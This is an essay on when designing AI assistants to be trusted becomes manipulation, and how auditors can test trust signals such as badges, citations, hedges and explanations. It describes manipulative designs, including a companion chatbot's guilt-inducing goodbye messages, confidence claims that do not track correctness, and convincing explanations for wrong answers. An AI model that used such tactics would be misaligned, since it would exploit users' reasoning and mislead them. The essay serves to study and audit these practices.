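# When Designing AI to Be Trusted Becomes Manipulation, and How to Test for It

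## What trust, persuasion and manipulation mean

Companies that sell AI assistants design them to win people's trust. They attach citations to answers, give the assistant a name and a warm manner, and let it draw on earlier conversations. Each of these is a trust signal, a feature of the interface or the assistant's behaviour that raises users' trust. Some signals help people decide when to rely on the assistant. Others lead people to trust it more than they should, and a company can use that excess trust to influence what they believe, buy, disclose or keep doing. Deciding when such influence becomes manipulation requires engineering research, philosophy and consumer law.

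One company might show a green "verified" badge beside a chatbot's answer only when separate software has found the answer's claims in a source that the user can open. People who use that product learn which answers they can rely on and which they should check. Another company might put the same badge on every answer after confirming only that it contains a link, and a new user would have no way to tell the two badges apart.

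### Trust and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on autopilots, industrial controllers and similar machines, gives a widely used definition of trust as an attitude. On this definition, trust is the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person being helped is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow, though an operator may trust an automatic controller and still have no time to switch it on. For judging a chatbot, it is more practical to define trust as a user's willingness to rely on a system without checking it. But workload and self-confidence also affect reliance, as Lee and See point out, so a study that counts unchecked answers will include some people who were just busy.

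Trustworthiness is a property of the system, and means how far it deserves to be relied on for a given task. A chatbot may deserve reliance for summarising a letter but not for working out a drug dose. Calibrated trust is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not. Too much trust and too little both do damage. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See also describe resolution, which is how finely a person's trust follows differences in capability. A badge on every answer does not improve resolution, even if the average level of trust is about right.

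Raising trust is therefore a poor goal in itself. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill said, "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life." She argued instead for trust that people place and refuse intelligently. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she added that misplaced trust has no value to the person who places it but can be quite valuable to "those in the business of duping others". She also dismissed the marketing claim that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong, because other people's trust is not evidence of trustworthiness. Download counts and star ratings for AI products have the same weakness. O'Neill also pointed out that the untrustworthy have to hide their untrustworthiness to succeed at all, which gives a bad company every reason to copy the signals of a good one.

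Signs of trustworthiness may be easy to copy. Lee and See report an online survey of over 1,400 people in which the credibility of websites depended heavily on their "real world feel", which included a fast response, a physical address and photographs of the organisation. In related work, a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, and an informal one made it seem less so. None of these details is obviously linked to the quality of the site or article. Lee and See advised designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust".

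*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) calls trust warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, meaning that someone could, at least in theory, change the trust by changing what the model can do. Its example is a user who trusts a model's predictions because the interface looks polished. Polish and accuracy tend to go together, since a large budget pays for both. But if an engineer made the predictions worse, the interface would look the same and the user would still trust them. That trust is unwarranted, even if the model is excellent and the user never comes to harm.

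### Persuasion, coercion, deception and manipulation

Once people trust an assistant, its maker can influence them, and much of that influence is unobjectionable. Suppose a company wants users of its free chatbot to move to a paid plan. Showing them the price and an honest list of what the plan adds would be rational persuasion, which Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, describe as offering reasons that a person can think about and evaluate. Locking users out of their saved work until they pay would be coercion, which restricts someone's options until only one rational choice remains.

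The company might instead announce that a discount ends tonight when it does not. This is deception, which means causing, or being likely to cause, a false belief. US consumer law adds that the belief must matter to the consumer's choice. Or the company could time the offer for the moment after a user has typed that she feels like a failure. Even if the offer is true and she is free to decline it, such timing can be manipulation, defined here as influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's reasoning.

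Susser and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, because a lie gets someone to reason correctly from a false premise. They also think manipulation can sometimes be justified. In their view, a cafeteria that puts healthier food at eye level is plausibly manipulating its customers, but providing a nutrition label is not manipulation. The benefit of the food placement may still outweigh the harm. Philosophers disagree more sharply about what distinguishes manipulation from other influence, which matters in practice because an investigator has to look for different evidence under each account.

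### Rival accounts of manipulation

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Influence is covert when the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. They argue that people can take account of an influence they know about and include it in their own explanation of why they chose as they did, but they cannot do this with a hidden influence. Online services are well suited to hidden influence because the companies behind them hold detailed profiles of users and can adjust what each one sees in real time.

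People can manipulate one another openly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists continual nagging and threatening to withdraw one's friendship among tactics that a reader could reasonably call manipulation. Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows a case in which a father tells his daughter all weekend that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York, until she cancels the trip. She may know exactly what he is doing. Klenk's digital example is a specialist in online marketing who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she nears thirty. She understands the targeting and tries to ignore it, but still begins to doubt whether she should remain childless.

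Susser and colleagues reply that overt guilt-tripping is usually a covert attempt that failed. Klenk also raises an objection that doesn't rely on intuitions about cases. If manipulation must be hidden, a salesman's trick stops being manipulation whenever the customer sees through it, so whether he is manipulating her depends on how alert she is. Policy would then focus more on educating customers and less on restraining salesmen. This seems right as a criticism of the strict version, but Susser and colleagues' account is less strict than Klenk allows. It treats *attempted* covertness as central and requires the target to be unaware only when the manipulation succeeds. A regulator can therefore judge a company's conduct by whether it tried to hide what it was doing. The cases of the daughter and the marketing specialist remain a problem for the account, since nobody in either case need be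 trying to hide anything.

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something, without caring whether the method used reveals any reasons the person may have for doing so. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), Klenk renamed this the indifference view, because "careless" suggested laziness and manipulators typically plan with great care. The later version also drops the need to prove a bad intention. A subscription that is hard to cancel has the function of locking customers in, whatever its designers intended. Similarly, a video recommender that optimises for watching time selects videos for that purpose, not because they give the viewer a reason to watch. On this view, even sound arguments can be manipulative if a politician uses them only because they win votes.

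A drawback of Klenk's view is its breadth. It counts parents who use whatever works on a small child as manipulators, and Klenk accepts this by treating manipulation as a description that leaves open whether the act was wrong. Klenk also concedes that avoiding an "overly broad categorisation of generative AI systems as manipulative" is a key challenge. To apply the view, Klenk suggests comparing the method someone chose with the method they would have chosen if they had aimed to reveal reasons. This is workable for an auditor with access to design documents but much harder for an outsider.

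Robert Noggle defines manipulation by what it does to the target's mind. His 1996 paper, *Manipulative Actions*, began from the wrongs that ordinarily decent people do to friends and relatives. In the account that grew out of that paper, as *Interpersonal Manipulation* summarises it, a manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator takes to be the norms of belief, desire or emotion. In his 2025 book, *Manipulation*, Noggle describes manipulation more simply as mistake-inducing, with flattery, nagging and emotional blackmail all working by putting a fault into someone's thinking or feeling. Hiding is only one way to do that.

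The 1996 wording does not cover the father in Klenk's story. He sincerely believes that his daughter ought to feel guilty, so by his own standards he is not inducing a mistake. A company that sincerely believed in its product would also fall outside the wording. Judging the mistake by a standard other than the manipulator's closes that gap, but then someone has to decide how much guilt, fear or affection is appropriate, and most consumer agencies have little practice at that.

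### An affectionate chatbot that hides nothing

A companion chatbot, which a company designs for an ongoing social or emotional relationship with the user, illustrates the difference. Imagine an app that displays "You are talking to an AI" on every screen. When the user types goodbye, the chatbot produces a message about how much it will miss her and how empty the evening will be. She knows it is software and can guess that the company wants her to stay.

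On the hidden-influence account, this is probably not manipulation, because she can see the affection, the artificiality and the commercial motive. The answer would change if the company had concealed something more specific, such as having picked this wording because it worked best on lonely people. An investigator who checked only for the AI label would miss that concealment and pass the product.

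On the indifference view, whether a message is manipulative depends on why the company chose it. If the company kept the sad farewell because it made sessions longer, and not to show users a reason to stay, the farewell is manipulative with or without the label. A reminder that the user had planned to finish a language exercise that evening would be different, because it points to her own reason to stay.

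On Noggle's account, whether a message is manipulative depends on how it affects the user. Suppose the software has no feelings to hurt. If a user knows this and the message still makes her feel guilty about leaving, her guilt is a mistake because it does not fit the facts. Another user may enjoy the same message as she would a line in a novel, without making any mistake. The evidence therefore has to come from users, and it may well differ between them.

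The working definition given earlier, bypassing or exploiting a person's reasoning, covers the guilty user. Under this definition, concealment is strong evidence of manipulation but not a requirement. The definition also does not imply that the user has lost her autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that someone can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, and that any loss of autonomy needs separate empirical proof.

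### Dark patterns and *The Luring Test*

Designers had a name for some kinds of manipulation well before chatbots. Harry Brignull, a user experience designer, coined "dark pattern" on 28 July 2010, when he registered darkpatterns.org as a library for naming and shaming deceptive interfaces. A dark pattern is a design that leads users into choices they would not otherwise make, against their interests. Many of the standard examples rely on concealment, such as trick wording beside a preselected box. Others are in plain view, such as "confirmshaming", which only works if people read the option to decline, because its wording is meant to make them ashamed to click it.

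The early examples mostly involved screens and buttons. On 1 May 2023, Michael Atleson, an attorney at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, applied the same concern to conversation in a blog post, *The Luring Test*. He wrote that many chatbots are "effectively built to persuade" and answer confidently even when the answer is fictional. He said people believe them because of automation bias, the habit of deferring to machines because they seem neutral, and anthropomorphism, which designers can encourage with personal pronouns and emojis. He called the result "unearned human trust" and said commercial firms were interested in tapping it.

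Atleson worried mainly that firms would steer people, "deliberately or not", into harmful decisions about money, health, education, housing or jobs. Steering means directing a system's outputs toward aims other than those the user set or would expect. He wrote that manipulation can be a deceptive or unfair practice when it causes people to act against their own goals, and that people should know when a commercial relationship is behind a recommendation. The post explained how FTC staff interpreted existing law, and it did not create a new rule. Its phrase "deliberately or not" fits Klenk's account better than any account that requires intention.

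### Earned and engineered trust

The intervention that Jacovi and colleagues use for warranted trust can also test whether trust is "unearned" in Atleson's sense. The test for a single feature is whether it would raise trust as much if the system were worse. Trust is earned when it comes from evidence that tracks the system's reliability and its loyalty to the user, and engineered when it comes from design features that would raise it just as much if the system were unreliable or disloyal.

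Suppose an engineer replaces the chatbot's model, which gets nine answers in ten right, with one that gets six in ten right, and changes nothing else. A badge that depends on a real check now appears less often, which gives users a cue to look more things up. A badge that appears on every answer gives them no such cue, though their trust may eventually fall as they run into errors.

Jacovi and colleagues turn the idea into an experiment. Researchers measure users' trust, then change the model's real trustworthiness by handicapping it, improving it or replacing it with an oracle, and measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the trust was warranted. A related measure is the acceptance gap, the share of correct answers users accept minus the share of wrong answers they accept.

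A company can design an AI to be trusted without manipulating anyone. Clear typography and a calm tone raise trust in good and bad systems alike, and few people would object to them. The concern begins when the company uses that trust to influence people's decisions in ways that bypass or exploit their reasoning.

A feature can also pass the reliability test but serve someone other than the user. For example, a shopping assistant might show a badge only beside product facts that the company has checked. A worse model would produce fewer badges, so the trust they create in those facts is earned. But if the company ranks products by the commission it receives, the recommendation can be bad for the customer even though every badge is accurate.

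Lee and See give some reason to expect customers to miss this. They distinguish three bases of trust: performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it, and whether it serves the user's interests). People separate these to some extent. In a study of a simulated pasteurisation plant, changes in performance affected ratings of trust in performance more than ratings of trust in process or purpose. But people also infer one from another, and after a run of accurate facts they can easily draw a conclusion about motive that the facts don't justify.

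So an auditor needs to ask whether the feature would raise trust as much if the system were less reliable, and whether it would do so if the system served someone else's ends. Degrading the shopping assistant's model would not answer the second question. The auditor would have to leave the model unchanged, raise the commission on one product, and check whether the ranking changes while the badges and the customers' trust stay the same.

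## Checking whether a trust signal tracks reliability

To find out whether a feature would raise trust just as much in a worse system, an auditor needs to know how often it appears on right and on wrong answers, and what users do when they see it. The auditor first lists the product's trust signals and writes down what each one implies to a user. The next step is to measure whether each signal appears more often when the answer is right, which requires only access to the product and a set of questions with known answers. The auditor then runs a randomised experiment to find out which answers people accept with and without the signal. Because the experiment needs participants, it makes sense to save it for the signals that matter most.

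### Listing the signals and what they imply

An answer's wording can also make it look reliable, though less obviously than a badge or confidence score. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) ran word-matching software over 368,644 real exchanges in which a user had replied to a checkable claim from an assistant. The software found an appeal to research, experts or another outside authority in 31.9% of the answers, but only 1.33% contained a written web address.

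Both figures are imprecise. The researchers inspected a small sample of the matches and found that about a third were not appeals to authority. Exporting the conversations probably stripped out many links, since only 0.5% of the records from Perplexity, a search assistant that normally shows its sources, contain a web address. Even so, an auditor should list "studies show" and a working link separately, because the link is the only one of the two that a user can open.

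| Signal | What it implies to a user | What to compare on right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Citation or link | A source supports this claim | Whether the link opens and the source supports the sentence |
| Appeal to authority | Competent people have established this | Whether anyone can find the research or expert |
| Confidence score | Answers with this score are right about this often | The share of right answers at each score |
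| Hedged or confident wording | The assistant is less or more sure here | How often hedges appear |
| Visible reasoning | These steps produced the answer | Whether a reader can find errors in the steps |
| Explanation | There are good grounds for the answer | Whether wrong answers get equally convincing explanations |
| Disclaimer | This answer may need checking | Whether the notice ever changes |
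| Badge | Something has checked this answer | What the check involves and which answers fail it |
| Typing delay | The assistant is thinking hard | Whether longer delays go with better answers |
| Human name or face | A capable, well-meaning adviser is replying | Usually nothing, since it appears on every answer |
| User ratings | Other people found these answers reliable | Whether ratings fall when answers are wrong |

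An advertised accuracy rate also belongs on the list, and a false one can bring an enforcement case whatever users make of it.

It is best to write down what a signal implies before looking at the data, and to check those implications with users, who can read more into a feature than its designers expect. *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (2025) describes interviews with people who had tried an AI tool with three verification functions, called source, double check and compare. One interviewee trusted the tool more because she could use the compare function when no double-check result was available. Another said that tools without such functions seemed not to care whether their information was true. These people were inferring the maker's attitude from the presence of some buttons. The interviews can't establish how common this is, but they suggest that a "verified" badge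 could make the company look conscientious as well as making an answer look right.

Human names and faces probably work in a similar way. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2026) reviews earlier research and concludes that human-like framing, apparent authority and fluent language often shape trust in chatbots more than accuracy does. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that a warm conversational style made people more likely to agree with a chatbot when it was wrong.

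### The likelihood ratio

Once an auditor has graded a sample of answers, she can work out what share of the right answers carry a given signal and what share of the wrong answers carry it. Dividing one share by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

P(signal | right) / P(signal | wrong)

Here P(signal | right) is the probability that the signal appears when the answer is right. The likelihood ratio matters because of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. The odds that an answer is right after a user sees the signal equal the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio.

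If an assistant gets 80 of every 100 answers right, the odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1 before the user sees any signal. If a badge appears on every answer, its probability of appearing is 1 for both right and wrong answers, so the ratio of the two probabilities is also 1. Multiplying the odds by 1 leaves them at 4 to 1, so a user who sees the badge should still be 80% confident. The same holds if the company puts the badge on half the answers at random, because the two probabilities are still equal. A signal with a ratio of 1 should therefore not change the user's trust.

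Now suppose the badge depends on a real check that 76 of the 80 right answers and 4 of the 20 wrong ones pass. The ratio is 95% divided by 20%, or 4.75. The odds that an answer with a badge is right rise to 19 to 1, or 95%. Only 4 of the 20 answers without a badge are right, so a user who sees no badge should drop from 80% confidence to 20%.

A notice under every answer saying that the assistant can make mistakes also has a ratio of 1. It may correct a user's general impression of the product, but it can't help her decide which answers to check.

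Measured ratios can be disappointing. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download. They asked each question once in full and once without a crucial detail, so a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two raters recorded whether each answer contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might".

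The models hedged 11.1% of their right answers and 24.7% of their wrong ones, so a hedge has a likelihood ratio of about 0.45 for the answer being right. The ratio for an answer without a hedge is 88.9 to 75.3, or about 1.18. Roughly 44% of all answers were wrong, compared with 64% of hedged answers and 40% of unhedged ones. Users could therefore learn something useful from a hedge, but very little from a plain, confident sentence.

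When a question lacked the crucial detail, the models asked for clarification about a third of the time and otherwise guessed. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong guesses, compared with 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete questions, a difference small enough to be chance. Sadi and colleagues had instructed the models to answer "accurately and concisely", and the request for concision may have discouraged hedging. Gemma 4 31B left 61% of its wrong answers unhedged and Nemotron 3 Super left 83%, so an auditor can't apply a ratio measured on one product to another.

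For a numerical confidence score, the auditor can calculate a ratio for each band of scores, such as the share of right answers scored above 90% divided by the share of wrong answers scored above 90%. Scores that a model simply states will probably do poorly on this test. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports no clear difference between the confidence that models gave to their right and wrong answers. Models gave some wrong answers near-zero confidence when the user had proposed them, but up to 60% when the assistant had. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) adds a possible reason. In its tests, a model's stated confidence predicted whether the model would later commit to the answer much better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

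The number of wrong answers in the sample limits how precisely an auditor can estimate the likelihood ratio. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, the auditor has to grade about 1,000 answers to collect 50 mistakes. If 10 of those 50 carry a badge, the true share of mistakes with a badge could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. If 95% of right answers also carry the badge, the likelihood ratio could be as low as 3 or as high as 8. That range rules out a ratio of 1 but is too wide to compare two fairly good badges. A sample of 100 answers would contain only about five mistakes, which is too few for a useful estimate.

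A citation can be useful even when its ratio is 1. If every answer has a link, the link's presence is no evidence that the answer is right, but a user who opens it may find that the source contradicts the answer. The auditor should therefore calculate one ratio for answers that have a citation and another for answers whose citation supports the claim. The benefit of supporting citations depends on how many users open them, or on whether software has already checked the sources.

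### Measuring what people accept

The likelihood ratio describes what a user should learn from a signal. Researchers measure how people actually respond by randomly assigning them to versions of the product that differ only in the signal. Everyone sees the same mix of right and wrong answers and accepts or rejects each one. Jacovi and colleagues' experiment, described in the previous section, instead changes the model and measures the effect on trust.

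The badge example uses invented figures to show what to look for. In the last row, users accept every answer with a badge and reject the rest.

| Design | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Acceptance gap | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No badge | 64 (80%) | 8 (40%) | 40 points | 72 |
| Badge on every answer | 76 (95%) | 16 (80%) | 15 points | 92 |
| Badge only after a real check | 76 (95%) | 4 (20%) | 75 points | 80 |

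A company that measured only how many answers users accept would put a badge on every answer, because that design wins the most trust. It also leaves users least able to tell right answers from wrong ones.

A company could defend the universal badge by counting correct decisions, meaning right answers accepted plus wrong answers rejected. Users make 76 correct decisions in 100 without a badge and 80 with a badge on everything. The score improves because the badge leads users to accept more answers, and most of the assistant's answers are right. Users accept 12 more right answers but also 8 more wrong ones, so the badge leaves them worse off if accepting a wrong answer is more than one and a half times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That is surely true for drug doses but may not be for film recommendations. It is best to report the two acceptance rates alongside the gap, so that readers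 can weigh the two kinds of error for themselves.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment similar to the badge experiment, with 162 people. Participants judged facts that an AI had extracted from articles about endangered animals, and about 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third read an explanation by a language model. The researchers told the third group that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. In fact, they had instructed the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", although it sometimes objected to a wrong answer.

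People accepted 86.5% of the answers when they had the explanation, 71.5% with the full article and 64.7% with the three paragraphs. The published averages imply that the explanation group accepted about 98% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, a gap of 39 points. The gap was about 65 points in both other groups. The explanation group also rated the AI's answers as more trustworthy and worked fastest, at 25 seconds an answer compared with 46 for people with the full article. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so a test that measured only accuracy would have missed the problem.

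This is good evidence about a check biased towards approval, but weaker evidence about explanations in general, because participants had been led to expect an independent verdict.

### Citations

Attaching irrelevant citations is the clearest test of whether people respond to the mere presence of a citation. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. For some of those who saw citations, the researchers replaced the links with random ones from other people's questions.

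Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for demographics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Random citations raised it by about 0.13, roughly a third as much, even though they gave people no good reason to trust the answer more. This effect is small and uncertain. The analysis treated about 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave ten, which makes the results look more precise than they are.

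Participants checked the citations on fewer than 10% of the answers that had them, even though Ding and colleagues counted hovering over a citation number to see the web address as checking. When participants checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than an answer without citations.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which 4,927 US adults rated AI-written search results on nine topics. Adding references raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, with no detectable difference between valid and invalid references. But the manipulation was milder than in the experiment with random links, and a reader could easily have missed the fault. In seven of the nine topics, the researchers replaced a single reference with a broken or invented one, and in the other two, the original search results already contained invented references.

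The same experiment included a purer case of a signal with a ratio of 1. Some participants saw a line stating what percentage of users had found the information helpful, but the researchers had chosen that percentage at random. Participants shown a low percentage trusted the result about 0.2 points less than those shown a high one.

Neither experiment recorded whether people accepted right answers more often than wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured this in a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Participants answered difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answers were right, whether they included an explanation, and whether they included links to sources, which were real and relevant.

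Without sources or an explanation, people agreed with 67.2% of Theta's right answers and 78.2% of its wrong ones. The gap between agreement with right and wrong answers was −11 points because the researchers had picked questions on which most people's intuitions were wrong. Adding sources raised agreement with right answers to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68.2%, which changed the gap to +5 points. Real sources therefore helped, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source still gave the correct answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but didn't open any. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this difference may reflect who they were.

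These experiments suggest that a relevant citation can improve people's judgement, but that people also give some credit to bad citations. An auditor should therefore test the product with the citations it actually produces, including the broken ones.

### Uncertainty wording

Researchers worried that language models hedged too little before they worried much about false citations. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) warned that models systematically failed to convey their uncertainty, which put people at risk of relying on wrong answers. The obvious remedy was to have models express doubt, which Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested in a 2024 experiment, before their work on sources. According to Irons and colleagues' summary, first-person hedges lowered people's trust in an AI and made people more accurate.

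Later results have been less encouraging. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people logic problems and visual estimation tasks. Participants answered alone, saw advice from a language model, and then answered again. Some of the advice came with a disclaimer or with highlighting on uncertain passages. These measures reduced reliance on bad advice, but generally did not make people better at choosing which advice to follow. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly following or wrongly ignoring the model.

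Li and Aral also tested highlighting, marking statements green if a search had supported them and orange if it had contradicted or failed to support them. Highlighting lowered average trust by 0.16 points, and trust fell even when green appeared alongside orange. They present this as a downside of making uncertainty explicit. But lower average trust could be good or bad for users, depending on whether they became more suspicious of the unreliable passages. Users rated whole answers, so their ratings don't show which passages they distrusted.

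Hedges may have less influence outside the laboratory. In Biswas and Lin's records of real conversations, expressions of uncertainty were linked to a relative increase of about 10% in users asking for evidence or confirmation rather than carrying on. The records do not show which answers were right, and users may have checked elsewhere without mentioning it. Still, an effect this small would not protect many users from a wrong answer.

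Hedges are useful to the extent that they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. The 0.45 ratio in Sadi and colleagues' results means that the hedges gave users some information to act on. A company that responded to criticism by hedging every answer would appear more modest, but it would raise the ratio to 1 and remove that information.

### Explanations and visible reasoning

Many assistants now show their reasoning, or a summary of it, before the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether this helps people who can't check the answer themselves. The researchers gave high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with AI answers that were right half the time. There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer, and each of the others also saw either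 the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments on both sides. The table shows the results beside those of Kim and colleagues.

| Experiment | Added to the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11 points |
| | Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −5 points |
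| | Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5 points |
| | Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3 points |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | +6 points |
| | Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | +21 points |
| | Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | +15 points |
| | Argument in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | +16 points |
| | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | +21 points |

Palod and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and that only the two-sided explanation improved people's judgement. Full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged, so the gap between the two was the same as with the two-sided explanation. The two-sided explanation instead led people to accept fewer wrong answers, which is useful if mistakes are serious.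 But each group made only about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones, so the margin of error on a difference between two gaps is nearly 20 points, and none of these comparisons is secure.

In both experiments, people given an explanation distinguished right from wrong answers slightly better than people given nothing. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, they did much worse than people given the article. An explanation may help a little when people would otherwise have to guess, but do harm when it replaces evidence they would have read. An auditor should therefore compare an explanation with whatever the product would show in its place.

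*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) fits this reading. In the study, 19 undergraduates judged a model's answers to competition maths problems. The students could already work things out for themselves, and seeing the model's justification didn't help them. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. AI raters that had made snap judgements from the answer alone improved from 55% to 85% when they got the justification.

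Zhu and colleagues also propose a measure that stops a reader from scoring well by agreeing with a model that is usually right. They sort answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a rater judged it correctly before seeing the justification. The score is the average share of correct verdicts across the groups, each with equal weight:

v_bal = (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP) / 4

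The four terms cover wrong answers the rater at first accepted, wrong answers rejected, right answers rejected, and right answers accepted. A rater who accepts everything scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

The researchers used mostly AI raters and found that more accurate models tended to score lower on this measure. Of the wrong answers that raters initially accepted from one small model, they caught 72% before it was trained on people's preferences and 60% after. The researchers suggest that this training made the explanations for wrong answers more fluent and convincing. If so, an old audit can stop being valid when the company updates its model, even if the update makes the model more accurate.

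Changing the style of the justifications or how confidently they were worded did not consistently help raters. Raters did better when the researchers added outside information, either a comparison with alternative solutions to a maths problem or an external fact-check. Explanations, like badges, seem most useful when they rest on a separate check of the answer.

Visible reasoning can also give users a chance to catch a mistake. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, Theta claimed that Brazil holds more than two thirds of South America's population, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the 12 explanations for right answers did. A contradiction was therefore a very good signal that the answer was wrong, but people still agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose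 explanations were inconsistent, compared with 83% of those whose explanations were consistent. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports a similar pattern with errors planted in displayed reasoning. People who missed the error trusted the answer about as much as people who had seen reasoning without one.

### How the check can mislead

Many studies ask people how much they trust a system, because questionnaires are cheap. The answers are related to behaviour, but not closely enough to replace measuring it. Among Irons and colleagues' participants, the correlation between stated trust in the AI and the share of its answers accepted was 0.57. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students called AI "terrible at math" but used it heavily because it was available at two in the morning, when no human expert was. A survey would have classed these students as appropriately sceptical. Conversely,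 Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that timely warnings made people less likely to follow manipulative recommendations, with no significant change in their self-reported awareness. A regulator who receives only trust scores from a company should ask for acceptance rates.

Recording behaviour doesn't solve the problem of low stakes. Li and Aral paid a flat $2.40 for the session, and Palod and colleagues paid a bonus of 25 cents for each correct judgement. Nobody lost money or took the wrong medicine. Some people would probably be more careful if they faced those risks, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a trial with 6,474 participants in which more than 60% followed a chatbot's high-stakes recommendations after a twenty-minute conversation.

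Errors are also unrealistically common in the laboratory. In these acceptance experiments, the AI was wrong between 30% and 50% of the time, and participants knew that their task was to judge it. A customer who has had forty good answers in a row is likely to be less alert, so people could accept wrong answers more often in a real product than in an experiment. A company could test this by repeating the experiment inside its product over several weeks, with a few harmless planted errors that it corrects immediately afterwards.

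An average can also hide a signal's effect on the people most at risk. Li and Aral showed some participants a description of AI search, adapted from Google's own, that praised its "high-quality web results" and listed some limitations. The description was the same whichever answer followed, and on average it had no effect on trust. But among people who had never used generative AI, it raised trust and willingness to share the results. References also raised trust more among people without a college degree and people who had never worked in technology.

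*The Decision to Verify* found that whether users checked an answer depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots. Some people checked whatever they saw, while others trusted by default. A design can therefore score well on average because habitual checkers do well with it, even if other users do not. For example, if 90% of users have an acceptance gap of 80 points and the other 10% have a gap of 10 points, the average is still 73.

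Auditors can report the gap separately for a group only if they have recruited enough people from it. Li and Aral's sample was broadly representative of US adults, but people aged 65 or over made up 9% of it, compared with 22% of the adult population. It included no one under 18. To audit a health assistant with mostly elderly users, or a homework assistant for teenagers, the auditor would have to recruit those users and run the experiment again.

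## Measuring whether a design changes what users decide

The acceptance gap measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, but not whether a design changes what they do next, such as which hotel they book, what they disclose or how long they keep talking. Researchers who study dark patterns use two methods. In an audit, they go through real products and count how often a pattern occurs. In a randomised experiment, like those on trust signals, they compare what people choose with and without the pattern. A regulator needs both methods to learn how common a pattern is and whether it changes what people decide.

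### Shopping sites and sign-up screens

For *Dark Patterns at Scale*, the standard audit of online shops, Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) searched 11,286 English-language shopping sites and found 1,818 dark patterns of seven types. The patterns appeared on 1,254 of the sites, or about 11.1%, according to *Dark patterns in e-commerce* (2022).

Rates like this depend heavily on which products researchers examine and how. A later audit, cited in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), found at least one dark pattern in 95% of popular mobile apps, with an average of seven per app. Both audits found that dark patterns were common, but at different rates. Neither shows how many people bought or agreed to something they didn't want.

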